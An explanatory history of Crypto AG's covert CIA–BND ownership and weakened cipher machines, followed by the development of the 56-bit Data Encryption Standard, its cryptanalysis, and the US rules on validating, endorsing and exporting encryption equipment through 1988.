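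The first machine with NSA-designed logic was the H-460. The Daily Herald article says that Crypto AG launched it in 1967, while Crypto Museum dates the logic to 1965 and the launch to 1970. According to the museum, it was badly built. The Italian Army ordered 280, returned the first 82, and had to wait until 1972 for an improved version. Hagelin's original promise could only keep strong machines away from certain countries, but the NSA could now supply weak machines that buyers took for an improvement.

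Hagelin was by then in his seventies, and the Americans worried about who would own the firm after him. French intelligence approached him in 1967 about buying it together with the Germans. The CIA later joined the Germans and insisted on leaving the French out. Hagelin sold the company on 4 June 1970, and on 12 June the CIA and BND agreed to own half each. The price was 25 million Swiss francs. Crypto Museum converts this to about $7 million and the Daily Herald article to about $5.75 million, which is closer at the exchange rate of the time.

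The new owners concealed their ownership through a Liechtenstein law firm and shares that named no owner. The German company Siemens was ready to pose as the owner if anyone became too curious. Only one member of the new board, Sture Nyberg, knew of the CIA's involvement. Siemens advised on products, which gave German codebreakers a way to influence the designs. The American company Motorola later built a cipher unit around software supplied by the NSA. According to the CIA history, annual sales rose from 15 million francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975.

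### Rival makers

Hagelin's promises were of little use if the countries he turned away could buy equally good machines elsewhere. In 1957 he told Friedman that Siemens had German permission to sell random-tape machines to every country outside the Soviet bloc. Siemens had already supplied Yugoslavia, and probably Egypt and India. Hagelin was tired of being the only manufacturer under restriction and was thinking of merging with Siemens.

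Western agencies responded by seeking influence over other manufacturers. German intelligence officers visited companies that entered the market and offered help with ciphers and export licences in return for machines whose messages they could read. Crypto Museum's list of companies under some form of control includes Siemens, Philips of the Netherlands, Transvertex of Sweden and the American firm Datotek. The degree of control varied, and for some firms the evidence is weak. Mils Electronic of Austria is listed, for example, but most of its machines used random keys, which nobody could weaken by changing the machine's design.

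The Philips case is better documented. Philips and Siemens developed a secure machine called Aroflex for NATO, and Siemens sold a civilian version that Dutch naval intelligence could read with a special device. In the 1980s the NSA learned that Turkey, a NATO member, planned to use Aroflex for its diplomatic messages. Siemens refused to make a special version for Turkey, but Philips worked with the NSA and a Dutch agency to supply machines that looked like Aroflex but contained a modified form of the civilian model, so the agencies could still read Turkey's messages.

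Gretag, another Swiss company, refused to cooperate with the agencies. After its founder, Edgar Gretener, died in 1958, the chemical company Ciba-Geigy bought the firm and later declined American offers because the business made money. A German intelligence officer remembered Gretag as the biggest danger to the operation. Libya bought its machines, and other countries threatened to follow. Crypto AG cut its prices to keep customers, and the agencies spread damaging stories about Gretag's equipment.

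In the early 1980s, American export law helped protect Crypto AG, a Swiss company to which it did not apply, from an American competitor, Datotek. Chile was unhappy with Crypto AG's ciphers and threatened to buy from Datotek. Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the agencies had placed at Crypto AG, replied that Datotek would not get an export licence. He was confident of this because he knew the NSA would back him up.

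### What the agencies read

Crypto AG's customers included Iran, India, Pakistan, the Vatican and several Latin American military governments. The Daily Herald article counts more than 120 countries over the company's lifetime, while the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* gives a figure of over sixty. Most figures on how much traffic the agencies read come from the agencies' own records.

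| Result | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intercepted cipher messages that the NSA could read in 1977 | About 57%, against an estimated 29% or less without Crypto AG | Leaked CIA and BND papers, through Crypto Museum |
| Share read from Crypto AG's electronic machines, about 1980 | 96% | The same |
| Share read from new Gretag machines, about 1980 | 7% | The same |
| Crypto AG's share of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded, at times including the 1980s | About 40% | CIA and BND histories, through the Daily Herald |
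| Share of Iranian messages that American agencies could read in the 1980s | 80 to 90% | CIA history, through the Daily Herald |

The 57 percent and 40 percent figures measure different things but are reasonably consistent. If the NSA would have read 29 percent without Crypto AG, the company accounted for about half of what it read in 1977. The 29 percent is an estimate by people with an interest in the operation's reputation, and nobody can check what customers would have bought instead. The NSA was also reading 82 percent of messages from Hagelin's older mechanical machines, such as the M-209 and C-52. These were breakable without any hidden weakness designed by the NSA, and Hagelin's promise had helped keep customers from replacing them with something better.

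The intelligence mattered in several crises. During the 1978 Camp David peace talks, the NSA read the Egyptian president's messages to Cairo. After Iranian militants took American embassy staff hostage in 1979, President Carter negotiated through Algeria, which also used Crypto AG machines. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director at the time, recalled in an interview that the agency could answer about 85 percent of Carter's questions about Iran's reactions.

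Sources disagree about whether the United States gave Britain intelligence help during the Falklands War of 1982. The CIA history credits the United States with passing Argentine secrets to Britain. Crypto Museum says that the NSA refused to help, and that the Dutch Navy gave the British its method of breaking the Argentine cipher machines.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its Western ties, so the operation mainly exposed the communications of weaker states. Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, connect it to the growing view among historians that developing countries were the main battleground of the Cold War.

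### Deceived customers and employees

The machines that governments bought to protect their secrets were designed to reveal them. The CIA history boasts that these governments were "paying good money to the U.S. and West Germany" to have their messages read, possibly by as many as five or six countries. Some customers were allies. The original plan allowed every NATO member to buy secure machines, but the NSA gradually removed Spain, Greece, Italy and Turkey from the list, over German objections.

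The histories largely avoid the question of what American officials learned about killings and repression by governments that used the machines. Kornbluh (2020), writing for the National Security Archive, asks whether officials had a duty to expose or stop such abuses.

Crypto AG's secret ownership endangered sales staff who did not know about it. Iran arrested one of them, Hans Bühler, in March 1992 and held him for nine months. The BND paid $1 million for his release, and the CIA refused to contribute. Crypto AG then dismissed him, and he took his suspicions to the press. At least six countries suspended or cancelled contracts during the publicity that followed, although Iran soon resumed buying. The affair frightened the Germans, who sold their half of the company to the CIA. The CIA kept the company until 2018.

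Customers had begun to find the weaknesses much earlier. Italy and Egypt complained about the H-460's cipher by 1976. In 1978 Yugoslav officials showed two Crypto AG employees how they had broken one of the company's machines. Argentina's navy found a flaw in the newer HC-500 series in 1979. It accepted a repair but asked the company not to tell Argentina's neighbours, so that it could exploit the flaw against them. Each repair had to satisfy the customer while still letting the NSA break the cipher, and these repairs made the NSA's work harder.

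Crypto AG's engineers caused similar trouble when they made its machines more secure. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, strengthened a voice encryption machine used by the Syrian Army, and the NSA could no longer read the messages it encrypted. The chief executive dismissed him in 1977, against the wishes of both American agencies, which thought he would be more dangerous outside the company. Frutiger gave a different account in 2020, saying that he had known about the operation, cooperated with it, and left because of his conscience.

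His successors in the laboratory were also hard to control. Mengia Caflisch, hired in 1978, designed a very strong cipher, and Crypto AG had built 50 machines with it before the NSA could step in. It sold them to banks, which the agencies did not regard as targets. In February 1979 her colleague Jürg Spörndli worked out that anyone with 100 characters of a message in both plain and enciphered form could break the HC-500. He had probably just attended a seminar by Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. The HC-500 had been on sale for only two years, and the NSA had meant its cipher to last at least twenty.

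## How the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard was settled, 1968 to 1977

A cash dispenser needs a cipher even if its messages don't need to be secret. The machine sends the customer's details to the bank's computer, which checks the account and replies with permission to pay. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) describes how a thief could tap an unprotected line, record a reply that authorises a payment, and resend it until the dispenser was empty. If the bank enciphers each reply together with a serial number, the thief can't reuse an old reply or make a new one without the key.

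IBM encountered this problem through Lloyds Bank in London. According to Konheim's *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology*, IBM began developing a cash dispenser for Lloyds in 1966, and the first went into service in Essex in 1972. The customer inserted a card and typed a personal number, and the bank used a cipher to check that the number belonged to the card.

Companies were also starting to send trade secrets between distant offices and to keep personal records on shared computers. The US government had similar needs. The Brooks Act of 1965 made the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) responsible for setting standards for government computers, and in 1968 the bureau began to study how to secure them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Data Encryption Standard* (1987), written for Congress, lists the growth of electronic money transfers and concern about files on private citizens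 among the reasons for a common cipher.

### Horst Feistel and Lucifer

IBM's engineers in Kingston, New York, first considered a cipher that Lester Hill had proposed in 1929. It enciphers blocks of letters by multiplying them by secret numbers, which an attacker can work out from a few messages in both plain and enciphered form. With only one secret multiplier, for example, an attacker who knows that 3 became 21 can tell that the multiplier is 7. Walter Tuchman, the project manager, saw this weakness and turned to Lucifer, a cipher that Horst Feistel had developed in IBM's research division.

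Feistel was born in Berlin in 1915 and left Germany in 1934, on the advice of an uncle who feared what Hitler's rearmament would mean for him. He studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Harvard. In 1944 he received American citizenship, a security clearance and a job on equipment that distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Later versions of this equipment send an aircraft a number, which the aircraft must encipher correctly and send back. A bank has much the same problem with a cash dispenser, since it needs to know whether the machine at the other end of the line has the key.

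After the war Feistel worked on cryptography for the US Air Force near Boston. He then moved to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the MITRE Corporation, research organisations with military contracts, and in 1968 to IBM, where Konheim became his manager.

The evidence that the NSA obstructed Feistel's earlier work is second-hand. Konheim quotes a biography of the mathematician Adrian Albert, a consultant to Feistel's Air Force group, by Albert's daughter Nancy. She writes that Feistel felt the NSA was stifling his interest in cryptography and that her father advised him to try IBM. She describes Feistel as "at the National Security Agency", but Konheim's account of his career includes no job there. Feistel may have been complaining about the agency's influence over Air Force research. There is no mention in the quoted passage of a specific project that the agency stopped.

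Feistel wanted to call his program "Demonstration", but his programming language allowed only short names, so he shortened it to "Demon". A colleague may then have suggested "Lucifer". When Tuchman asked where the idea for the cipher came from, Feistel pointed to a paper on secrecy that Claude Shannon had published in 1949. Shannon recommended spreading the influence of each letter over a long stretch of enciphered text, so that counting letters in a short stretch reveals little. He also wanted the relation between the key and the enciphered text to be as complicated as possible. He suggested that a designer could achieve both by repeating two simple operations many times. Feistel alternated substitution, which replaces small groups of bits, with rearrangement, which moves bits to new positions.

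IBM applied for a patent on Feistel's design in June 1971, and the government imposed a secrecy order on 17 October 1973. Feistel had already described his ideas in *Scientific American* that May, so the order could hardly keep them secret. The government lifted it after four weeks. Victor Siber, then a patent lawyer at IBM, suspected that officials had wanted something to bargain with. He also recalled that IBM withdrew its European applications because of the order.

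### The calls of 1973 and 1974

Ruth Davis, who directed the bureau's computer institute, wanted a cipher whose method anyone could read and whose security depended only on the key. Her institute had little experience with ciphers, so she asked the NSA to judge the candidates. Some of the agency's technical staff moved to the bureau, including Dennis Branstad, who led the project.

The bureau published its first call for ciphers on 15 May 1973. In December the NSA reported that none of the entries was suitable, and it began to design a cipher itself. According to the NSA's internal history of the 1970s, Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, then discovered that Tuchman was adapting Lucifer for general use. The agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work jointly on the design. IBM submitted the resulting cipher after the bureau's second call, in August 1974, and by October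 the NSA, which had helped to prepare it, had found it acceptable.

The agency offered to test IBM's cipher, advise on its substitution tables, and certify that it knew of no mathematical weakness. In return it wanted a shorter key and asked IBM not to publish all its reasons for the design.

Soviet eavesdropping on American telephone calls had settled the argument inside the NSA over whether to help. The agency also saw an advantage in a single standard, because codebreakers would have fewer designs to worry about if one cipher drove out its competitors. Officials hoped for a cipher that would resist everything except exhaustive key search on very expensive equipment. Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, later told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) that the aim was to protect individuals and companies "against anyone other than a country with a dedicated effort" to break the cipher. This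 aim did not fit well with the reason for helping, since the Soviet Union was such a country.

The bureau published the proposed cipher in March 1975 and invited comments. Twenty-nine companies, agencies and other bodies responded. Eight said the cipher was not secure enough, ten complained that it would put computers not built around 64-bit blocks at a disadvantage, and one pointed out that the government had no policy on exporting devices that used it. IBM agreed to let anyone in the United States use its patents for the standard without paying. The Commerce Department approved the standard in November 1976, the bureau published it in January 1977, and it took effect that July.

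### How the cipher works

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) encrypts a message in blocks of 64 bits, or eight characters. A device splits each block into two 32-bit halves, left and right, and then performs the following steps 16 times. Each pass is called a round.

1. It copies the right half into eight groups of six bits. Neighbouring groups overlap, so 32 bits fill 48 places.
2. It selects 48 of the 56 key bits, a different selection in each round, and combines them with the 48 message bits by Vernam's rule, which gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ.
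3. It looks up each group of six bits in a table, which gives four bits in return. The eight tables, called S-boxes, produce 32 bits in all.
4. It rearranges these 32 bits so that the output of each table affects six different tables in the next round.
5. It combines the result with the left half, again by Vernam's rule, and swaps the two halves.

The receiver can undo a round without running the tables backwards. Suppose each half has only four bits, the left half is 1010, the right half is 0111, and steps 1 to 4 turn 0111 into 1100. Combining 1010 with 1100 gives 0110. The receiver gets 0111, which has only changed sides, and 0110. The receiver uses the same key to turn 0111 into 1100 again, then combines 1100 with 0110 to recover 1010. One circuit can therefore both encipher and decipher.

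The tables give the cipher its strength. The other steps only move or combine bits, and an attacker could describe them with simple equations, much like those of Hill's cipher. Larger tables would have made the cipher stronger, but Coppersmith, one of its designers at IBM, says that tables taking six bits in and giving four out were the largest that let the whole cipher fit on one chip in 1974.

### From 128 bits to 56

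The key was shortened from 128 bits to 56 in two steps, and IBM made the larger cut in its own product. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, IBM had developed two ciphers before the standard. Lucifer had a 128-bit key, and the cipher for cash dispensers, which IBM based on Lucifer, had a 64-bit key. The NSA tried to persuade IBM to go from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. The popular account, in which the NSA cut the key from 128 bits to 56, combines these two reductions.

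IBM and the NSA agreed on a 56-bit key before the public process could affect the choice. According to the National Bureau of Standards report, the designer said at a later workshop that the published draft was exactly what IBM had submitted. Outsiders who commented in 1975 were therefore objecting to a decision that had already been made.

Tuchman told Konheim that the limits of chip design had determined the key length. This may explain why IBM did not use 128 bits, but it explains the reduction from 64 to 56 less well. A DES key is still 64 bits long, with eight bits used only to check for errors, so the device had to accept all 64 anyway.

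Meissner's *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976) records an argument about how hard a longer key would be to build. Whitfield Diffie, then at Stanford University, said that only about a fifth of the circuitry depended on the key. DES uses 48 key bits in each of its 16 rounds, 768 in all, so it has to use its 56 bits repeatedly. A longer key could supply the 768 bits with less repetition. Engineers from Collins Radio, which was building DES equipment, replied that the cipher already nearly filled a single chip, and that a more complex one might have to wait another two years. Another participant mentioned that the Swiss firm Gretag supplied SWIFT, a network for messages between banks, with equipment that used a 2,000-bit key.

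### The million-chip machine

Diffie and the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman designed a machine to show that 56 bits were too few. They presented it at the bureau's workshop in August 1976 and published it the following June in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (Diffie and Hellman, 1977). An attacker would need one block of text in both plain and enciphered form. The machine would encipher the plain block under one key after another until the result matched the enciphered block. Its million chips would each test a million keys a second, for a total of a trillion keys a second.

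At that speed, trying all 72,000 million million possible 56-bit keys takes 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours. On average, the search finds the key halfway through, after ten hours. Adding eight bits to the key multiplies the time by 256.

| Key length | Where it came from | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | The NSA's request | About 5 minutes |
| 56 bits | The standard | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | IBM's cash-dispenser cipher | 213 days |
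| 128 bits | Lucifer | About 10 billion billion years |

Diffie and Hellman estimated that the machine would cost $20 million and that finding each key would cost about $5,000. At that rate, recovering the cost of the machine would take 4,000 keys, or about four and a half years. The same machine would have found a 48-bit key for about $20 and a 64-bit key for about $1.3 million. They expected cheaper computing to cut the cost of finding a 56-bit key to perhaps $50 within ten years.

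The bureau gave a very different figure, 17,000 years, for searching all the keys with its own DES equipment. That figure was for a single device built for practical tests, not a million fast chips. The workshop's estimates for specialised machines were more useful.

| Design | Cost | Time to try every key | Earliest completion | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing supercomputer with added hardware | $9 to 11 million | 23 to 91 years | 1978 | None given |
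| 1,000 cards of ordinary chips | $4 million | 9 years | 1979 | 70% |
| 200 fast processing units | $13.5 million | 3 months | 1982 | 60% |
| A million special chips | $72 million | 1 day | 1990 | 10 to 20% |

The workshop's million-chip machine cost more than three times as much as the Stanford one, mainly because the engineers expected to pay $50 for each chip and doubted that a $10 chip could do the work. They also expected the machine to use 12 megawatts of power, including cooling, compared with 400 kilowatts for the Stanford design. One objection was that available chips needed 40 microseconds to test a key instead of one. At that speed the search would take 33 days instead of 20 hours, a delay that an intelligence agency might well accept for an important message.

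The summary at the front of Meissner's report gives only the conclusion that a one-day search would cost tens of millions of dollars and be impossible before 1990. The estimate that a $13.5 million machine might finish the search in three months by 1982 appears only later in the report. McDonald, a Bell Laboratories engineer, proposed a $4 million design that would take nine years. He added that circuits were improving tenfold every four years, and estimated that after eight years his search would take about a month.

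The bureau promised to review the standard every five years. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective by the bureau under its later name, reports that the bureau and Tuchman already knew DES could be made stronger by enciphering each block three times with different keys. This raises the effective key length to 112 or 168 bits. The bureau did not stress this option in its public reply. Diffie had asked at the workshop for the standard itself to provide for multiple encryption.

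Critics answered that some data would stay sensitive for more than five years and that users would struggle to change ciphers once they had bought the equipment. They had a point about the equipment. Landau's survey of DES lists bank transfers and civilian satellite links among its later uses. In a foreword to a book about the machine that broke DES in 1998, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using the cipher because they had invested so much in it. Branstad recalled in 1986 that researchers at the bureau and the NSA had themselves expected the technology to last about 30 years.

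The cost of a search may also explain why officials thought a 56-bit key could still protect against the Soviet Union. A machine that needs ten hours for each key finds fewer than 900 keys a year. A Soviet listening post could record thousands of calls on open lines, but if each caller used a different DES key, Soviet codebreakers would have to choose a few to break. The NSA faced the same limit, and it too could choose its targets, spending $5,000 on a foreign ministry's key if it judged the key worth that much. This is an inference from the figures, as the declassified passages do not give the agency's calculations.

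### Differential cryptanalysis

Thirteen years after DES took effect, Biham and Shamir (1990) published a mathematical shortcut for breaking ciphers like it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. The attack could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. It was faster than exhaustive search on versions with up to 15 rounds, one fewer than the real cipher.

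The attacker must be able to get messages of their choice enciphered under the secret key. The method compares pairs of these messages. For example, the four-bit messages 1010 and 1001 differ in their last two bits. If the device combines both with the key 0110, it gets 1100 and 1111, which also differ in their last two bits. Any other key would leave the same difference, because it flips the same bits in both messages. The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing the key.

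The tables then give some output differences more often than others. When two inputs to the first DES table differ by 110100, only eight of the 16 possible output differences can occur, and one of them, 0010, appears for a quarter of the input pairs. The attacker uses these uneven frequencies to predict how a difference between two messages will change from round to round. Most pairs of messages don't follow the predicted path, but a pair whose final difference matches the prediction probably did, and the attacker can use it to work out some of the key bits.

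Coppersmith revealed in 1994 that IBM's designers had known this method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". They had chosen the tables and the rearrangement of bits to resist it. One rule was that no input difference could produce the same output difference in more than eight of the 32 possible pairs. Another required two inputs that differed in one bit to give outputs that differed in at least two. A small difference therefore spread to more tables in later rounds, and each affected table made the attacker's prediction less likely to hold.

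In the best case for an attacker, the difference affects three neighbouring tables in every second round and none in the rounds between. The difference passes through all three tables as predicted with probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir later found a way to skip the prediction for a few rounds at the beginning and end, so that it has to hold for only 12 rounds, and the difference affects the tables in six of those. The probability of this is (1/234)⁶, or about 1 in 160 trillion, which agrees with their estimate that the attack needs about 160 trillion chosen messages.

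This is fewer than the 72,000 trillion keys in an exhaustive search, but the attack is much harder to carry out because the owner of the secret key has to encipher the chosen messages, whereas attackers can test keys on their own machines. At 16 microseconds per block, the speed Konheim gives for a DES chip, the owner's device would need about 80 years to encipher them.

DES was therefore strong against mathematical shortcuts and weak against exhaustive search, as the NSA had wanted. An agency with $20 million to spend on chips might break it, but a rival with clever mathematicians and little money would fail. The weakness was also public, since anyone could read the key length in the published standard and calculate the cost of a search. Crypto AG's customers, by contrast, had to discover for themselves that someone had weakened their machines.

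A longer DES key would have defeated the million-chip machine but done little against differential cryptanalysis, which depends mainly on the tables and the number of rounds. The designers had also not prepared for linear cryptanalysis, a shortcut that the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. It needs less text than differential cryptanalysis and does not require the attacker to choose that text. Coppersmith considered this attack, too, harder in practice than exhaustive search. He acknowledged that a stricter rule for the tables would have given more protection, and as far as he could remember the team had not used one.

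### Three accounts of the NSA's part

Many people suspected in the 1970s that the NSA had hidden a secret way into the cipher, known as a trap door. They included David Kahn, who wrote *The Codebreakers*. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas asked in 1975 whether the agency had exerted undue influence, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had its staff investigate. The committee published a short summary of their classified findings as *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). IBM's designers later gave their own accounts, as did the NSA in an internal history.

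| Question | Senate committee, 1978 | IBM participants | NSA history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why 56 bits? | The NSA convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough | Limits of chip design, according to Tuchman | A compromise after the NSA tried to get IBM from 64 bits to 48 |
| Who shaped the tables? | IBM, with indirect help from the NSA | IBM, which knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 | IBM and the NSA, working closely together |
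| Did the NSA weaken the method? | No | No | No, it helped to strengthen the tables |

All three accounts deny that there was a trap door, and other evidence supports them. IBM hired two outside experts, the computer scientist Edward Glaser and the mathematician James Simons, who had worked for an NSA contractor. Glaser claimed he could break Lucifer with 20 pairs of plain and enciphered text but failed. Simons reported finding no attack much better than trial and error. The standard included the tables in full, so outsiders could also check them. In 1976, Hellman and six colleagues found several of the design rules by studying the tables. Later research on differential cryptanalysis showed what those rules were for.

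The sources disagree about who thought of the rules. At the bureau's second workshop, IBM's designer said that the company had arrived at them independently and that some matched classified ones. According to NIST, Tuchman said at a workshop that he had changed the tables to meet a security requirement he had not known before. Both statements could be true if IBM found most of the rules and the NSA added one. In *DES S-box Generator*, De Meyer and Vaudenay examine how IBM generated the tables, which the published rules do not explain.

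The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accurately stated that the NSA convinced IBM to accept a reduced key, but it left out the most important point, that the agency had wanted an even shorter key and wanted to keep exhaustive search possible. The committee also said that IBM had made all the pertinent decisions, whereas the NSA history says that the agency "unquestionably exercised an influential role". In 1979 Inman publicly called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it. Corrigan-Gibbs considers this statement misleading, if not incorrect. Inman's denial was fair about the tables, but not about the key length.

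The internal history is probably the best evidence on the key length, since Johnson wrote it for colleagues with security clearances and the admission reflected poorly on the agency. But he wrote about 20 years after the events, and his dates are inconsistent: he says the public dispute broke out in July 1977, but that the bureau called a workshop to calm it in August 1976. The NSA first released his text in 2007 with the crucial sentences blacked out. That version showed that the two sides had compromised on 56 bits, but not that the agency had asked for 48. A later release restored that figure and the passage on Soviet interception.

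The committee's staff also asked scientists how long the standard would remain safe. The overwhelming majority thought that, for at least five to ten years, it would be more than adequate for the unclassified data it was meant to protect. The NSA was confident enough in the standard to recommend it to the Federal Reserve Board for transferring money.

IBM could have answered much of the suspicion about the tables by publishing its reasons for them. It kept those reasons secret at the NSA's request, because they would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, a method that works against many ciphers. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) applied it to a range of ciphers besides DES. The secrecy protected an American advantage in codebreaking as long as nobody else found the method, but it also meant the NSA could not show the public that it had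 helped strengthen the tables.

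## Which firms could build and sell encryption equipment, 1977 to 1988

From January 1977 anyone could read how DES worked and build a device that used it. *The Data Encryption Standard*, a 1988 survey by Miles Smid and Dennis Branstad of the National Bureau of Standards, notes that nobody inside the United States needed a security clearance or a licence to do so. But most buyers wanted a finished product, and the government could set conditions on products. Federal agencies had to buy DES as hardware, which the bureau tested. From 1982 the NSA endorsed finished equipment, and the State Department decided on each export.

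### Hardware for federal buyers

The standard required federal agencies to use DES in electronic hardware or in firmware, a program fixed in a memory chip. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Data Encryption Standard*, the bureau required this because hardware was faster and officials thought it more reliable and harder for an attacker to alter "behind the user's back". Some outside commenters on the draft had asked for the rule. It also suited export control, as the office noted, although the bureau did not give that as a reason.

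Private buyers could ignore the rule. A company called Computation Planning announced a software version of DES in November 1975, more than a year before the bureau issued the standard. The bureau supplied program listings for testing. By 1988, according to Smid and Branstad, a personal computer could encrypt up to 20,000 bits a second in software, about 30 times as fast as the first DES chip Intel had put through the bureau's tests ten years earlier.

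Software may have been the more common choice. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987) cites a 1985 survey by *Security* magazine in which 48 percent of respondents used encryption software and 19 percent used hardware. Readers of a security magazine are not typical, and their programs may have used other ciphers, but the figures suggest that much private encryption relied on products the bureau had not tested.

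### Validated chips and their makers

A DES chip with one wrong number in its tables could still decipher its own messages, so its maker might not notice the fault, even though another firm's chip would decipher some of those messages into nonsense. The bureau therefore tested, or "validated", each design. *Validating the Correctness of Hardware Implementations of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (Gait, 1980) describes 291 test cases that exercised every part of the cipher, followed by a long series of randomly chosen ones.

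A manufacturer selling to American companies needed little more than the published standard, competent engineers and IBM's free patent licence. Only equipment sold to the federal government had to be validated. The table lists some of the firms that obtained validation, taken from NIST's official list and its *Technical Information on Validated DES Devices* (1991).

| Maker | First validation | Product |
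|---|---|---|
| Collins | October 1977 | Chip for its own network encryptor, not for sale separately |
| IBM | November 1977 | Cards for terminals, later units for data lines and large computers |
| Motorola | November 1977 | Chip |
| Intel | January 1978 | Slow chip, 640 bits a second |
| Burroughs | March 1978 | Chip |
| Fairchild | December 1978 | Set of four fast chips, 12.8 million bits a second |
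| Western Digital | August 1979 | Chips for other manufacturers |
| Nixdorf | January 1980 | Module for its own computer, built in West Germany |
| Racal-Milgo | January 1980 | Stand-alone encryptors for data lines |
| Advanced Micro Devices | January 1981 | Chip |
| Texas Instruments | February 1982 | Chip |
| AT&T | September 1983 | Chips, the first of them not for sale |
| Chase Manhattan Bank | July 1984 | The bank's own encryption device |
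| Cylink | January 1987 | Fast chip |

GTE Sylvania, Univac, General Electric, Docutel/Olivetti and Lexicon also obtained validations. So did John E. Holt and Associates and Front Line Software, which put DES on memory chips for IBM personal computers. The Office of Technology Assessment counted 28 validated devices from 11 vendors by January 1987. The official lists also include 28 devices, but from about 20 makers, so the figure of 11 is probably wrong or is based on a narrower definition.

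This market was much more open than the one for government cipher machines. A bank could design its own device, and a maker of cash dispensers could add encryption without learning any secrets. Competition also made the equipment fairly cheap. By 1988 a DES chip cost less than $100, a board for a personal computer less than $1,000 and a stand-alone unit less than $3,000.

### NSA endorsement

Even if a product's chip encrypted correctly, a thief might open the case and copy the key, or a fault might send messages out unencrypted. Federal Standard 1027, issued in April 1982, therefore required equipment to have an enclosure with locks and alarms and to test itself frequently. That October, the NSA began to endorse products that met the standard. The National Bureau of Standards first validated a manufacturer's DES component, and the manufacturer then submitted the whole product to the NSA.

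The National Research Council reports that the NSA had certified more than 400 DES products by 1986. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 400 models in only 32 product families, so many of the models must have been versions of the same machine. Seventeen of the families encrypted voice, 14 encrypted data and one encrypted files.

The endorsement also influenced private buyers, who could not judge a cipher themselves. Smid and Branstad name government approval and the lack of any successful attack as the two main reasons DES spread. The NSA could therefore damage the market for DES equipment by ending its approval, without forbidding anyone to make or buy it.

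### Licences to export

Every DES product was on the Munitions List, even equipment that only checked whether someone had altered a payment order. The State Department therefore decided on exports case by case, with the NSA's advice. Concern about exports had already influenced the design of the standard. Smid and Branstad recall that when the bureau considered a longer key in 1976, there was concern that any change in length would make the devices impossible to export to all potential markets.

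Banks had a relatively good chance of getting licences. They needed to exchange payments with their branches and other banks overseas, and officials could see who would use the equipment and for what. The Office of Technology Assessment confirms that the government could license DES for use abroad and that bankers had built their international methods on it. A Docutel/Olivetti cash dispenser validated in 1982 bore the name Nordisk Sparadata, which suggests a Scandinavian customer.

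In February 1987, the office asked the NSA about a new line of encryption modules. The NSA replied that American companies operating in Europe should be able to use them, as should foreign subsidiaries that stayed under American ownership. Other foreign firms might obtain them if this served American interests, depending on the country. The statement did not cover DES, but officials probably ranked applicants for DES licences in much the same way.

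### The same chip for a bank and a foreign manufacturer

Suppose that in 1980 a bank in Chicago and a manufacturer in Munich each want 200 of Western Digital's DES chips. The bank is building encryption into its cash dispensers, and the manufacturer wants to sell encryption units to companies across Europe.

The bank would proceed as follows.

1. It learns that the bureau validated the chip in August 1979. The bank is not a federal agency and does not need a validated chip, but the test is reassuring.
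2. It orders the chips from Western Digital, as it would any other component. No official has to approve the sale.
3. It builds the chips into its dispensers and chooses its own keys.
4. If it wants to send ten dispensers to its London branch, it needs an export licence. It can name the user and the purpose, and the equipment will stay under American ownership, so it has a good case.

The manufacturer in Munich faces a harder task.

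1. Western Digital needs a licence before it can ship any chips, but the manufacturer cannot name the final users because it has not yet found its customers.
2. The NSA might accept a unit for a German car maker but worry that a foreign ministry would buy the same unit.
3. If the licence is refused or takes too long, the manufacturer can build DES from the published standard, after checking whether IBM holds patents in the countries where it wants to sell.

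The last step was realistic. NIST records that Nixdorf built a DES module from a standard type of logic circuit in Paderborn, West Germany, for its own computer, and that the National Bureau of Standards validated it on 7 January 1980. A refusal from Washington would have delayed the Munich firm and cost it money, but once the firm had built its own product, it could have sold it without American permission, subject to German rules.

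We infer the outcome of the Munich application from the licensing rules, since none of the official reports describes an individual decision from 1980. The rules do show that the State Department could delay a customer who wanted a cheap chip immediately, but had much less power over a company with good engineers.

### A plan for secret ciphers in sealed modules

In 1984 the NSA started the Commercial COMSEC (communications security) Endorsement Program. The agency planned to replace DES with ciphers that it would design and keep secret. Manufacturers would receive these ciphers inside sealed modules, coated so that nobody could open a chip and work out the design. Type 1 modules would protect classified information. Type 2 modules would replace DES for protecting unclassified government messages and private business.

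The NSA then said it would stop endorsing new DES products on 1 January 1988, except those for electronic payments. Customers could keep using products it had already endorsed. The agency said DES was so widely used that it had become an attractive target for adversaries, but that it knew of no security problem with the cipher. Some users still concluded that DES was no longer safe, and reportedly put off buying any protection at all.

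The NSA chose eleven companies to make the modules: AT&T Technologies, GTE, Harris, Honeywell, Hughes Aircraft, IBM, Intel, Motorola, RCA, Rockwell International and Xerox. Other firms could buy modules and build them into radios, computers or telephones only if they met four conditions.

- The firm had to be free of foreign ownership, control or influence.
- It needed a government security clearance for its premises, because the design information was classified.
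- Its product had to make "obvious market sense" in the NSA's judgement.
- It had to show that it could meet the agency's standards of quality and reliability.

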